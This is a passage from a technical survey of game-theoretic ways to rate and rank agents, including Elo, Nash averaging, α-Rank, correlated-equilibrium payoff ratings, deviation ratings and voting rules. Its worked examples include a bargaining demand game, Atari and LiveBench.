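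Another approach is to extend the pool systematically. PSRO, for instance, repeatedly adds a best response to an equilibrium of the current table. Wang, Ma and Wellman, in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call the choice of what to add next the strategy exploration problem. The type of equilibrium used also matters. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, kept the order of moves in the empirical game instead of reducing it to a table. This let them require each player's choices to be sensible even in situations that normal play never reaches, which rules out some empty threats. In their experiments on games with complex hidden information, this stricter equilibrium led to better models than an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

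Matches with players from outside the pool are a more direct check. Serrino and colleagues also tested DeepRole on a website where people play Avalon. When it joined four human players, it won 60 percent of its games, while a human in the same position won 48 percent. DeepRole played only 80 such games, and the standard error of its win rate was 5.5 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But DeepRole had never trained with people, and the result doesn't depend on which other programs the researchers chose for the meta-game.

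### More than two players

Simulating every combination becomes expensive as the number of players grows. In a symmetric game with $N$ players and $S$ strategies, the number of different combinations is

$$\binom{N+S-1}{N}.$$

With 17 algorithms, there are 153 possible combinations for two players, 969 for three and 74,613 for six. Li and Wellman's design needs far more, because it covers every combination of individual agents. With three negotiators and 170 agents, there would be about 4.9 million combinations, and simulating each 20,000 times would take 98 billion games. Finding the maximum-entropy equilibrium also becomes harder. With two players, a strategy's expected payoff is a weighted sum over the opponent's choices, but with three it involves products of the opponents' probabilities, which Li and Wellman's program can't handle directly.

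Jordan and colleagues faced this problem with six manufacturers as players and six programs, which can form 462 combinations. Each game used more than seven processor-hours. They grouped the manufacturers into three pairs, with both members of a pair using the same program, which left only 56 combinations. At their minimum of 28 games per combination in the 2005 analysis, this saved about 80,000 processor-hours. But when a player in the smaller game switches programs, two manufacturers switch together. The resulting regret therefore only approximates what a single manufacturer would gain or lose by switching, and the error is likely to be larger for programs that interfere with their own copies.

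Slow agents cause a similar problem even when there are few strategies. Serrino and colleagues also tested DeepRole against two opponents that search ahead before each move. These opponents took too much computation to include in the full five-player meta-game, so the researchers compared them with DeepRole only in pairs.

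## Ratings from Nash equilibria and from evolutionary dynamics

The payoff table for a meta-game of 17 algorithms has 289 entries. A rating system reduces payoffs or match results to one number per algorithm, which can then be used in a leaderboard. Elo, the best-known system, places every agent on a single scale of strength. Nash averaging rates agents by how well they perform against equilibrium opponents. α-Rank scores a strategy by how long it would last in a population whose members copy strategies that earn more.

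### Elo and its single scale

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings have even chances of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each match, player $i$'s rating changes by $K(S_{ij} - \hat p_{ij})$, where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, a player gains 16 points for beating an equally rated player and about 3 for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

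Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula, so the odds multiply. If A beats B 75 percent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C 75 percent of the time, then under the formula A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can fit the results exactly only if this relation holds for every three agents. If A beats C only 80 percent of the time, no ratings fit all three results, even though A is clearly the strongest.

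Elo ratings cannot predict the winner in rock-paper-scissors. Each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts even chances in every match, although paper always beats rock.

Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo using only its value network, a version using only its policy network, and an older program, Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70 percent of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60 percent of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The researchers' extension of Elo gives each agent two extra numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and adds $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the rating difference. With this term, the formula can favour A over B, B over C and C over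 A at once, and it predicted the right favourite in all three pairings. The extra numbers improve predictions but don't determine which agent is best.

Copies of an agent also distort Elo ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 percent of the time, so all three have the same rating. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that adding a second copy of C raises B by 63 points, because B now has another opponent it usually beats, and lowers A by 63. According to the Elo formula, B should then beat A about two times out of three, but B still loses 90 percent of their matches.

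In a general-sum game, it isn't clear who won. If the player with the higher payoff wins in the demand game, agents that demand 5 and 7 both beat an agent that demands 3, and they draw with each other because both get nothing. The agent that demands 3 comes last, although it is the only one that reaches a deal with every opponent.

Elo is still useful despite these objections. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compared methods that choose which agents and tasks to sample next and update a ranking as the scores come in. Elo reliably reduced ranking errors with limited data. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method based on voting, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on real scores from Atari agents.

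### Copies in the pool

A rating is clone-invariant if adding copies of a strategy to the pool changes no rating. The uniform score isn't clone-invariant. If a pool for the demand game contains $k$ opponents that demand 3 and one of each other kind, the uniform scores of agents that demand 3, 5 and 7 are

$$3, \qquad \frac{5k+5}{k+2}, \qquad \frac{7k}{k+2},$$

so the agent that demands 5 leads when $k$ is 1 or 2, and the agent that demands 7 leads when $k$ is 3 or more.

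This can happen without anyone cheating, because a pool may contain several snapshots from one training run, or several versions of one algorithm with slightly different settings. The agents are neural networks, so it is hard to tell from their parameters whether two of them behave the same way.

Duplicate tasks cause the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task, on which C is strong, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88 and reverses the ranking.

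### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, starts from a table of log-odds,

$$A_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. The entry is positive if $i$ usually wins, zero if the two are evenly matched, and $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. Two imaginary players each choose an agent, possibly at random, and the first player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent wins. This meta-game is zero-sum. If one agent has better than even odds against all the others, both players choose it. If the agents form a cycle, the players have to randomise.

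The meta-game may have several equilibria. Because it is a zero-sum game for two players, however, any average of equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, and exactly one of them, $p^*$, has the highest entropy. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against opponents drawn from $p^*$:

$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p^*_j.$$

This is NE-regret with a minus sign, so every agent that the equilibrium uses has the highest possible rating, 0.

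In the 90 percent cycle, $p^*$ gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and all three have a rating of 0. After someone adds a second copy of C, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. An opponent drawn from this mixture behaves as before, so every rating is still 0. Adding copies doesn't change the ratings in any such meta-game, because an equilibrium remains an equilibrium however an agent's probability is split among its copies, the highest-entropy rule splits it evenly, and the sum in the formula stays the same.

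Making ratings invariant to clones makes them less stable. Suppose A beats B 82 percent of the time, B beats C 82 percent of the time, and A and C are almost evenly matched. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of 0. If A has the edge instead, it is favoured against both B and C, so the equilibrium uses only A. B's rating then drops to −1.5, while C's stays close to 0. A few lucky results between A and C can therefore decide whether B ties for first place or comes last. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way. They prove only that an equilibrium of slightly wrong data is an approximate equilibrium for the true data, meaning that nobody could gain much by leaving it.

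### Agents against tasks

Nash averaging also works when agents are scored on tasks rather than against each other. It uses a zero-sum game in which one player chooses agents to maximize the expected score and the other chooses tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score over the equilibrium distribution of tasks. Duplicate tasks split the weight that a single copy would get, as duplicate agents do.

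Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with each game's scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. The "agents" included a human player and one that acted at random. The human tied with the best programs, although programs had seemed to do better than humans on this benchmark. The researchers conclude that the benchmark has too many games that suit current programs and too few that test specifically human skills. But the tie arises partly because the method gives the same rating to every agent that the equilibrium uses. It doesn't mean that the human matched the best programs on a typical game.

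An opponent who picks the tasks will concentrate on a few hard ones. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, and agent B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. In equilibrium, the opponent puts all the weight on the third task, so B is rated above A, although A's average is 0.67 and B's is 0.43. If someone adds a task so hard, or so badly designed, that every agent scores 0 on it, the opponent chooses only that task and all agents tie. Balduzzi and colleagues write that, apart from the extra computation, there is no harm in including all available tasks. This is true of duplicates and easy tasks, but broken tasks can distort the ratings. They also warn that the method is adversarial, depends on the quality of the data, and takes away the evaluator's control over what counts.

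*Nash without Numbers* (2026) used the same kind of game with coarser scores, giving each agent one of four grades on each Atari game according to the quartile of its score. The strongest agent was Rainbow, a program that combines several improvements to one learning algorithm. Earlier work had ranked Rainbow first under nine voting rules that weight all games equally, and it stayed first even when an adversary chose the games.

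### Why Nash averaging needs a zero-sum game

Different equilibria of a general-sum game can favour different agents, and the average of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. The proof that exactly one equilibrium has the highest entropy therefore no longer works.

Choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy doesn't preserve clone invariance either. In the demand game with one agent for each demand, this rule selects the equilibrium that uses all three demands. If the pool contains four copies of the agent that demands 5, choosing evenly among them is an equilibrium with an entropy of 1.39, while the equilibrium that uses all three demands has an entropy of 1.27. The rule therefore switches to opponents who all demand 5. The regrets for demanding 3, 5 and 7, which were all 0, become 2, 0 and 5.

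An evaluator could make a symmetric general-sum game zero-sum by replacing each payoff with the difference between the two players' payoffs. In the demand game, this gives the agents that demand 5 and 7 a rating of 0 and the agent that demands 3 a rating of −3. The rating then measures how much more an agent earns than its opponent, so an agent can improve its rating by lowering both payoffs if its opponent's falls more. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends Nash averaging beyond zero-sum games and uses coarse correlated equilibria to keep the ratings clone-invariant.

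### How α-Rank works

In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) instead asked which strategies would persist if players kept switching to whatever earned more. Their method works for any number of players and any payoffs.

The evaluator first estimates a payoff table, as in any meta-game, then assigns each player's role a population of $m$ individuals (for example, 50) who all use the same strategy. Occasionally one individual switches at random to another strategy (a mutation). Members of that population then compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever earns more. When an individual using the old strategy meets one using the new strategy, it copies the new strategy with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the new strategy's payoff minus the old one's.

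Mutations are so rare that the new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. The probability that it takes over, called the fixation probability, is

$$\rho(\Delta) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta$ is zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of selection. With 50 individuals, a strategy that earns the same as the old one takes over 2 percent of the time. If $\alpha\Delta$ is 0.1, it takes over almost 10 percent of the time, and if $\alpha\Delta$ is 1, it takes over 63 percent of the time. If $\alpha\Delta$ is −0.1, the chance is only 0.07 percent.

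These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states. A state is a joint strategy, which lists the strategy that each population currently uses. At each step, one population gets a random mutant. If population $k$ has $|S^k|$ strategies, the probability of moving to a state in which only that population has switched is

$$\eta\,\rho(\Delta), \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\sum_k (|S^k| - 1)},$$

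and otherwise nothing changes. Here $\Delta$ is how much more the new strategy earns while the other populations stay as they are. With finite $\alpha$, the chain can get from any state to any other, so it has a unique stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run. These shares, often called masses, are the α-Rank scores.

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. At high $\alpha$, selection is so strong that populations almost never switch to a strategy that earns less. The remaining switches form a graph, with an arrow from one joint strategy to another if a single player can make the change without loss. In some groups of joint strategies, every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out. The process can move around inside such a group forever, and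 Omidshafiei and colleagues call this random movement a Markov-Conley chain. The group may be a single equilibrium that any player would lose by leaving, or a cycle such as the one in rock-paper-scissors.

If a game has several of these groups, the process stays in whichever it reaches first, so there is no unique ranking. α-Rank avoids this by keeping $\alpha$ large but finite, or by allowing harmful switches with a tiny probability, so that the process occasionally jumps from one group to another.

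### α-Rank in the demand game

For symmetric two-player games, α-Rank has a simpler, single-population version that compares two strategies by what each earns against the other. In the demand game, an agent that demands 5 earns 2 more than an agent that demands 3, and an agent that demands 7 earns 4 more. Under strong selection, both displace the agent that demands 3, which almost never returns. Agents that demand 5 and 7 both earn nothing when they meet, so each replaces the other with probability $1/m$. The resulting α-Rank masses for agents that demand 3, 5 and 7 are 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

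In this result, a demand that earns 5 against its own copy ranks equal to one that earns nothing against its copy. The comparison uses only matches between different strategies, so it leaves out what a population playing a single strategy would earn. Omidshafiei and colleagues mention an alternative in which each individual's payoff depends on everyone in the population. A single agent that demands 3 among agents that all demand 7 would then earn 3 while the others earned almost nothing, and its strategy would begin to spread.

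Using two populations, one for each role, gives a different answer. The process then has nine states and settles at the pure equilibria, (3,7), (5,5) and (7,3). To leave any of them, a population must adopt a demand that lowers its payoff by at least 2. With large but finite $\alpha$, each equilibrium gets a third of the mass, so all three demands tie in each role. If harmful switches are instead equally rare regardless of how much they lower the payoff, (5,5) gets about 39 percent. The answer is unique once the evaluator has chosen a rule for rare mistakes, but that rule then determines how much weight each equilibrium gets.

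### What α-Rank gains and loses

α-Rank's main advantage is that it gives a ranking for every finite game, including general-sum games with many players. Omidshafiei and colleagues used it on three- and four-player Kuhn poker, with 64 and 256 joint strategies. Its computing time is at most proportional to the cube of the number of joint strategies. This makes it much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium in general, but the number of joint strategies still grows quickly. For example, 17 algorithms in six separate roles produce about 24 million.

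In 2026, Li and colleagues used α-Rank to compare game-playing programs, some of which a language model had evolved. In the games with three or four players, they rotated the programs through the seats and played about 17,100 games in each environment before calculating the α-Rank masses.

The method can also show that an agent does not improve steadily during training. Omidshafiei and colleagues rated 56 snapshots of AlphaZero as it learned chess. The last snapshot ranked first, with a mass of 0.39, but one from 86 percent of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones. Of ten agents in a simulated soccer game, six had some of the mass, and the researchers found many cycles among them.

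However, α-Rank is not clone-invariant. In one-population rock-paper-scissors, each move has a mass of 1/3. If a second rock is added, strong selection gives paper 0.4 and each of the other three agents 0.2. Scissors now loses to two agents, so the population leaves scissors twice as fast, while paper gains from the extra rock. Copies of an agent that others displace do not change the other agents' masses. In the one-population demand game, for example, the other two agents keep half the mass each, however many copies there are of the agent that demands 3.

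The method also ignores payoff size when selection is strong. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the Nash equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank still gives each 1/3. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, which is useful because, with separate populations for each role, the players' payoffs need no common unit. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. A high mass doesn't mean a high payoff either. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the mass goes to mutual defection. Omidshafiei and colleagues present α-Rank as a description of which strategies survive, not as advice about which to play, and the masses make more sense read that way.

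The masses are also easy to mistake for margins of skill. *Verification Required* (2026) used α-Rank to compare language models in a persuasion game, where one model sends messages to another. In the smaller of its two settings, Kimi K2 had practically all the mass among senders, and the runner-up, GPT-5 mini, had about $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$. When there are only two strategies, the ratio of their masses is $e^{(m-1)\alpha\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their payoffs. The study set both $\alpha$ and $m$ to 50, so a payoff difference of only 0.012 would produce a ratio that extreme. In the larger setting, Grok 4.1 led among senders with 0.59, and Kimi K2 had 0.41.

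Others have objected to the way α-Rank models learning. In α-Rank, a population may switch to any strategy that earns at least as much as its current one, whereas a reinforcement learner that trains against fixed opponents looks for the best one. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers only switches to a best response that strictly raises a player's payoff. For example, if both players in the demand game demand 3, either one can switch only to 7, not to 5. Joint policies in the same inescapable group get the same score, and those outside any such group get zero.

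### How many matches a ranking needs

α-Rank treats the payoff table as exact, but evaluators have to estimate it from noisy matches. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues worked out how many matches are enough in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019). Suppose that all payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, and that whenever a player switches strategy while the others stay the same, its payoff changes by at least $\Delta$. With infinitely strong selection, every arrow in the graph is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of matches for each joint strategy exceeds

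$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of joint strategies and $K$ the number of players. With ten agents, two players, payoffs between −1 and 1, a smallest difference of 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of error, this is about 7,200 matches for each of 100 joint strategies. If the smallest difference is 0.01, it is about 719,000.

If two payoffs are exactly equal, no number of matches is enough to show that they are, because one will always look slightly higher. In the one-population demand game, the agents that demand 5 and 7 share the mass only because they earn the same when they meet. If noise made one appear slightly better, strong selection would give it nearly all the mass.

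The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so Rowland and colleagues also ran experiments. They sampled match results from known payoff tables so that they could check each estimated ranking against the correct one. With finite $\alpha$, reasonably accurate rankings required around 1,000 matches per joint strategy in both a soccer game with ten agents and three-player Kuhn poker. Stronger selection required more matches, because it magnifies small differences in payoff.

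An evaluator can save matches by concentrating on comparisons that are still undecided. Rowland and colleagues' method keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and stops sampling a pair once the intervals no longer overlap. The soccer game still involved 900 comparisons, and with the stricter intervals the method reached its limit of 100,000 matches. It used most of them on a few very close pairs and left others unresolved. With looser intervals, it needed about a tenth as many matches and still made fairly few errors.

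The remaining uncertainty should appear in the ranking. Rowland and colleagues show how to calculate the lowest and highest mass an agent could have, given the intervals around the payoffs. A simpler approach, which *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses for a tournament, is to resample the matches, recompute the masses each time and report their spread. Both methods account only for noise in matches between particular agents, not for differences between training runs.

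### Ranking styles of play

Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied α-Rank to a game in which the players' interests mostly agree. Two players colour the blocks of a grid, and neighbouring blocks should have different colours. A player earns 1 point for each neighbouring block with a different colour and loses 2 for each with the same colour. A player also loses 10 for trying to colour a block that is hidden or already coloured, and both players lose 1 if they choose the same block.

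The researchers defined 11 styles of play, such as preferring warm colours or blocks with many neighbours. They trained a policy for each style without a partner, rewarding it for following its preferences. They then simulated every pair of styles 5,000 times, leaving the preference rewards out of the payoffs, and ran α-Rank with populations of 100.

In the top-ranked pair, player 1 preferred warm colours and blocks with few neighbours, and player 2 preferred cool colours and blocks with many neighbours. The high ranking makes sense because two such players rarely choose the same colour or block. The pair had a mass of 0.42 with $\alpha = 2$ and nearly all the mass with $\alpha = 10$.

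In Koliou and Vouros's payoff table, the pair of styles that α-Rank ranks highest is a Nash equilibrium, although they present this as a case where α-Rank and Nash equilibrium disagree. The players in that pair earn 3.17 and 3.22, and neither could gain by switching style. The pair that Koliou and Vouros call an equilibrium is not one, because player 1 earns 3.15 and could earn 3.22 by switching.

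The ranking also depends on very small payoff differences. The two players have the same styles and rules, so swapping their roles should make no difference. Yet when the top-ranked pair swaps roles, the player who prefers warm colours earns 3.15 instead of 3.17, and the pair drops out of the top six. Payoffs in the table differ by up to 0.02 even between two players with the same style, which suggests that differences of this size are noise. With $\alpha = 10$ and populations of 100, a payoff difference of 0.01 gives one of two strategies about 20,000 times the mass of the other.

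On two other grids, different pairs came first, with masses of 0.18 and 0.34 at $\alpha = 2$. Both pairs still combined a player who preferred warm colours with one who preferred cool colours. When Koliou and Vouros averaged the payoffs over all three grids, the pair that came first had not done so on any single grid. In this pair, player 1 preferred to reuse a few colours, and player 2 preferred cool colours and blocks with many neighbours.

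## Ratings from correlated equilibria and from voting rules

Adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings from Nash averaging, but the method works only in two-player zero-sum games. α-Rank works in any game, though extra copies can change its ranking. Replacing Nash equilibrium with coarse correlated equilibrium gives a rating that copies do not affect (it is clone-invariant) in general-sum games with any number of players. Another approach uses voting rules, treating each task or match as a vote on which agents did best.

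### Why correlated equilibria are easier to use

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise separately, so the probability of a joint strategy is the product of their individual probabilities. These products make the equilibria hard to find, and the equilibria may be isolated points. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ with which a mediator draws each joint strategy $a$. The conditions are linear in these unknowns, so a linear program can find an equilibrium efficiently. For a meta-game with two players and 17 algorithms, the linear program has 289 unknown probabilities and 34 conditions. The number of unknowns still grows quickly with the number of players.

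Linear conditions also make the set of equilibria convex, which means that any mixture of two equilibria is an equilibrium. The shared coin flip that decides whether two friends both go to the opera or both go to the football is one such mixture. Because the set is convex, an evaluator can select a single equilibrium by maximising a suitable function, such as entropy.

The stricter correlated equilibrium also has linear conditions, but more of them, because a deviating player can respond differently to each recommendation, as *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) explains. With two players and 17 algorithms, there are 544 conditions.

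The two notions also treat copies of a strategy differently. In the game of chicken, the mediator's plan is to tell both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise to tell only one of them to swerve. A driver who is told to swerve can't tell what the other will do, and has no reason to disobey. Now let the game include a second copy of "swerve", which the mediator uses only when the other driver goes straight. A driver who hears the original instruction then knows that the other will swerve, and could earn 7 instead of 6 by going straight. The plan is no longer a correlated equilibrium, although drivers who follow it do exactly what they did before. It is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because drivers must decide whether to follow the plan before they hear their instructions. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) proves that coarse correlated equilibrium is the only solution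 concept that meets a short list of requirements, including that strategies with the same payoffs are interchangeable.

### Payoff ratings

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, proposed rating a strategy by what it earns on average when the mediator recommends it:

$$r_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

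In two-player zero-sum games, this rating method is equivalent to Nash averaging if it uses the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. For other games, the suggested choice is a coarse correlated equilibrium close to the strictest one, which players would lose the most by leaving. A strategy's rating is undefined if the mediator never recommends it. Stopping slightly short of the strictest equilibrium and then maximising entropy avoids this, because every joint strategy gets some probability.

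Marris and colleagues give an example using win rates from the 2018–19 English Premier League football season. Liverpool beat every club except Manchester City, but City drew with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Chelsea beat Palace, Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The method gives clubs in such a cycle the same high rating, although Leicester and Palace were in the middle of the table. Marris and colleagues consider this a strength, since no club in a cycle is clearly better than the others. But each pair of clubs met only twice, so the cycle could be partly luck.

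Payoff ratings are not clone-invariant when the evaluator chooses the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Suppose two agents each go left or right, and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The distribution in which all four combinations are equally likely is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because an agent that always goes left or always goes right still matches half the time. This distribution has the highest entropy, and it gives left and right a rating of 1/2 each.

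Now suppose that both agents' options include a second copy of "left". Making all nine combinations equally likely is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that always goes left would match two times out of three instead of five out of nine. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the rating of left is about 0.72, and the rating of right is still 0.5. Copying "left" creates more combinations in which both agents go left, and spreading probability over more combinations raises entropy.

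The near-strictest equilibrium avoids the problem in this game because the mediator almost always makes the agents match. But Marris and colleagues acknowledge that ratings based on correlated equilibria are "not automatically invariant to strategy repeats". They suggest deleting duplicate strategies before calculating the ratings. This is easy when payoffs are exact, but when they are noisy, the evaluator has to decide how similar two strategies must be to count as duplicates.

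### How deviation ratings work

*Deviation Ratings* solves the problem by rating strategies on what a player would gain by leaving the mediator's plan. If player $i$ commits in advance to $a_i'$ while everybody else follows the plan, the expected gain is

$$\delta_i(a_i') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no gain is positive. The method looks for the strictest equilibrium in four steps:

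1. Find a distribution $\sigma$ that makes the largest gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Identify the strategies that prevent this largest gain from going any lower. Fix their gains at that value, which becomes their rating.
3. Keep those gains fixed, and make the largest of the remaining gains as small as possible.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until every strategy has a rating.

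Each round solves a linear program and fixes the rating of at least one strategy, so a two-player game with each player choosing among 17 algorithms takes at most 34 rounds. The ratings are zero or negative, and higher is better. A rating of −1 means that a player who switched from the plan to that strategy would lose 1 on average.

The ratings are unique even though the equilibrium may not be, because they come from the optimal values of linear programs, and all optimal solutions to a linear program have the same value. The evaluator therefore never has to choose between equilibria that fit equally well.

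The method also preserves dominance. If strategy A earns at least as much as strategy B whatever the other players do, then switching to A gains at least as much as switching to B under every distribution, so A's rating can't be lower than B's.

The method is clone-invariant. Copying a strategy adds a condition identical to an existing one, which rules out nothing new. It also adds joint strategies, but these have the same payoffs as existing ones, and the mediator can divide probability among the copies without changing any gain. The same combinations of gains therefore remain possible. The method depends only on the largest gain, which, unlike entropy, stays the same when a gain is listed twice.

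For similar reasons, a new strategy that randomises among existing ones gets the average of their ratings, weighted by the probability of playing each, and leaves all other ratings unchanged. In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings equal Nash averaging ratings up to a constant.

### Deviation ratings in the demand game

In the demand game, a player who always demands 3 earns 3 whatever the other does. The players share at most 10, so they can't both average more than 5 under the mediator's plan. The largest gain in the first round is therefore at least $3 - 5 = -2$.

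To reach −2, the plan has to give both players exactly 5 on average and waste nothing. So it can use only (3,7), (7,3) and (5,5), and the first two must be equally likely. Let $p$ be the probability of each. A player who leaves the plan to demand 5 gets a deal unless the other demands 7, so the gain is

$$5(1-p) - 5 = -5p.$$

A player who switches to demanding 7 gets a deal only if the other player demands 3, so the gain from switching is $7p - 5$. Both gains are at most −2 if $p$ is between 2/5 and 3/7, so the first round fixes the rating of demanding 3 at −2.

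The second round minimizes the larger of $-5p$ and $7p - 5$. This happens at $p = 5/12$, where both equal −25/12, or about −2.08. The plan uses (3,7) and (7,3) with probability 5/12 each and (5,5) with probability 1/6. The cautious demand of 3 ranks first, and the other two tie just below it.

A player who follows the plan averages 5. A player who abandons it and always demands 3 earns 3, while one who always demands 5, or always demands 7, averages 35/12 (about 2.92). So the rating measures how well a fixed demand does against an opponent who still follows the plan.

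Payoff ratings order the demands differently. Near the strictest equilibrium, the mediator almost always pairs a demand of 7 with a demand of 3, so the payoff ratings for demanding 3, 5 and 7 are close to 3, 5 and 7. The top demand is 7 by payoff rating, 3 by deviation rating and 5 by uniform score.

An evaluator might reasonably reject the deviation ranking. Two agents trained by different companies usually have no mediator, and an agent that always makes the same demand couldn't follow a mediator's recommendations. The rating also doesn't reward agents that demand 5 for earning 5 each when they meet. The method selects a plan because players would lose a lot by leaving it, which is no evidence that anyone would start following it. The gap of 1/12 between first place and the rest is also small compared with the noise in many payoff tables.

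The payoff units also matter, because the first step compares one player's gains with another's. Tripling player 1's payoffs changes the strictest plan, and player 2's three demands then tie at −72/35, or about −2.06. Player 2's ranking changes even though neither player's preferences have. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs has no effect.

### Tests of deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* first applies the method to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others and both players lose 8 if they make the same move. The researchers added a fourth strategy, which plays rock, paper and scissors in the game's Nash equilibrium proportions. Rock ranks first by uniform score, followed by paper, the equilibrium mixture and scissors, but all four tie at about −2.8 by deviation rating.

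They then filled the pool with strategies that mix the three moves in various proportions. When most of the pool played close to paper, scissors had the highest uniform score. The deviation ratings stayed equal and changed only when the range of strategies changed. For example, when every strategy played scissors only a minority of the time, the cycle disappeared and paper had the highest rating.

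The next test used LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks, with data from August 2024. The researchers set up a game with three players, two of whom each choose a model while the third chooses a task. Let $T(m,t)$ be model $m$'s score on task $t$. The payoffs are

$$G_A = T(m_A,t) - T(m_B,t), \qquad G_B = -G_A, \qquad G_{\text{task}} = |G_A|.$$

The task player is rewarded for choosing tasks that separate the two models, so unlike the adversary in Nash averaging, it gains nothing from a task that every model fails. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Each was strong on a different task; Claude, for example, was strong at writing code and Gemini at summarising. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the tie shows that the method can rank models with different strengths equally. A possible weakness is that the task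 player is also rewarded when a task separates models for a bad reason, such as one model failing to follow an answer format.

The researchers used the same kind of game to rate 20 Atari players, including a human. The human ranked 18th by uniform score but 7th by deviation rating, because humans still did relatively well in some games that the programs found hard. Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tied for first, and each did much better than the other two in at least one difficult game.

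A further experiment tested whether ratings help improve a population. The researchers began with eight random policies for each player, estimated the payoff table and rated the policies. They then replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies and repeated the process. At each step, they computed the coarse correlated equilibrium gap in the full game, which measures how much players could gain by switching to any policy, including ones outside the population.

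In three-player Kuhn poker, a zero-sum game, selecting by either uniform score or deviation rating reduced the gap. In Sheriff, a general-sum game in which a smuggler can bribe an inspector, only selecting by deviation rating reduced it. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of rating matters more when interests only partly conflict, but it comes from one game of each kind and involved no learning. The measure of success also favours deviation ratings, because both are based on the same equilibrium. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both ratings, so a smaller gap didn't mean players earned more.

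### Tasks and matches as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) ranks agents with voting rules. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents by their scores on it, and a voting rule combines these rankings, so scores on different tasks don't need a common unit. If several agents play together, each match can be a voter that ranks its participants.

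Their example is a pentathlon with three agents. One event ranks them A, B, C, another A, C, B, two rank them C, A, B, and the last ranks them B, C, A. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, and ahead of B in three. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. But A and C each win two events, so they tie if the winner is whoever comes first most often. They also tie under the Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, and under Elo.

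A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majorities can form cycles. A maximal lottery deals with this by choosing among the agents at random. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of voters who prefer agent $x$ to agent $y$, minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

$$\sum_x p_x M_{xy} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y,$$

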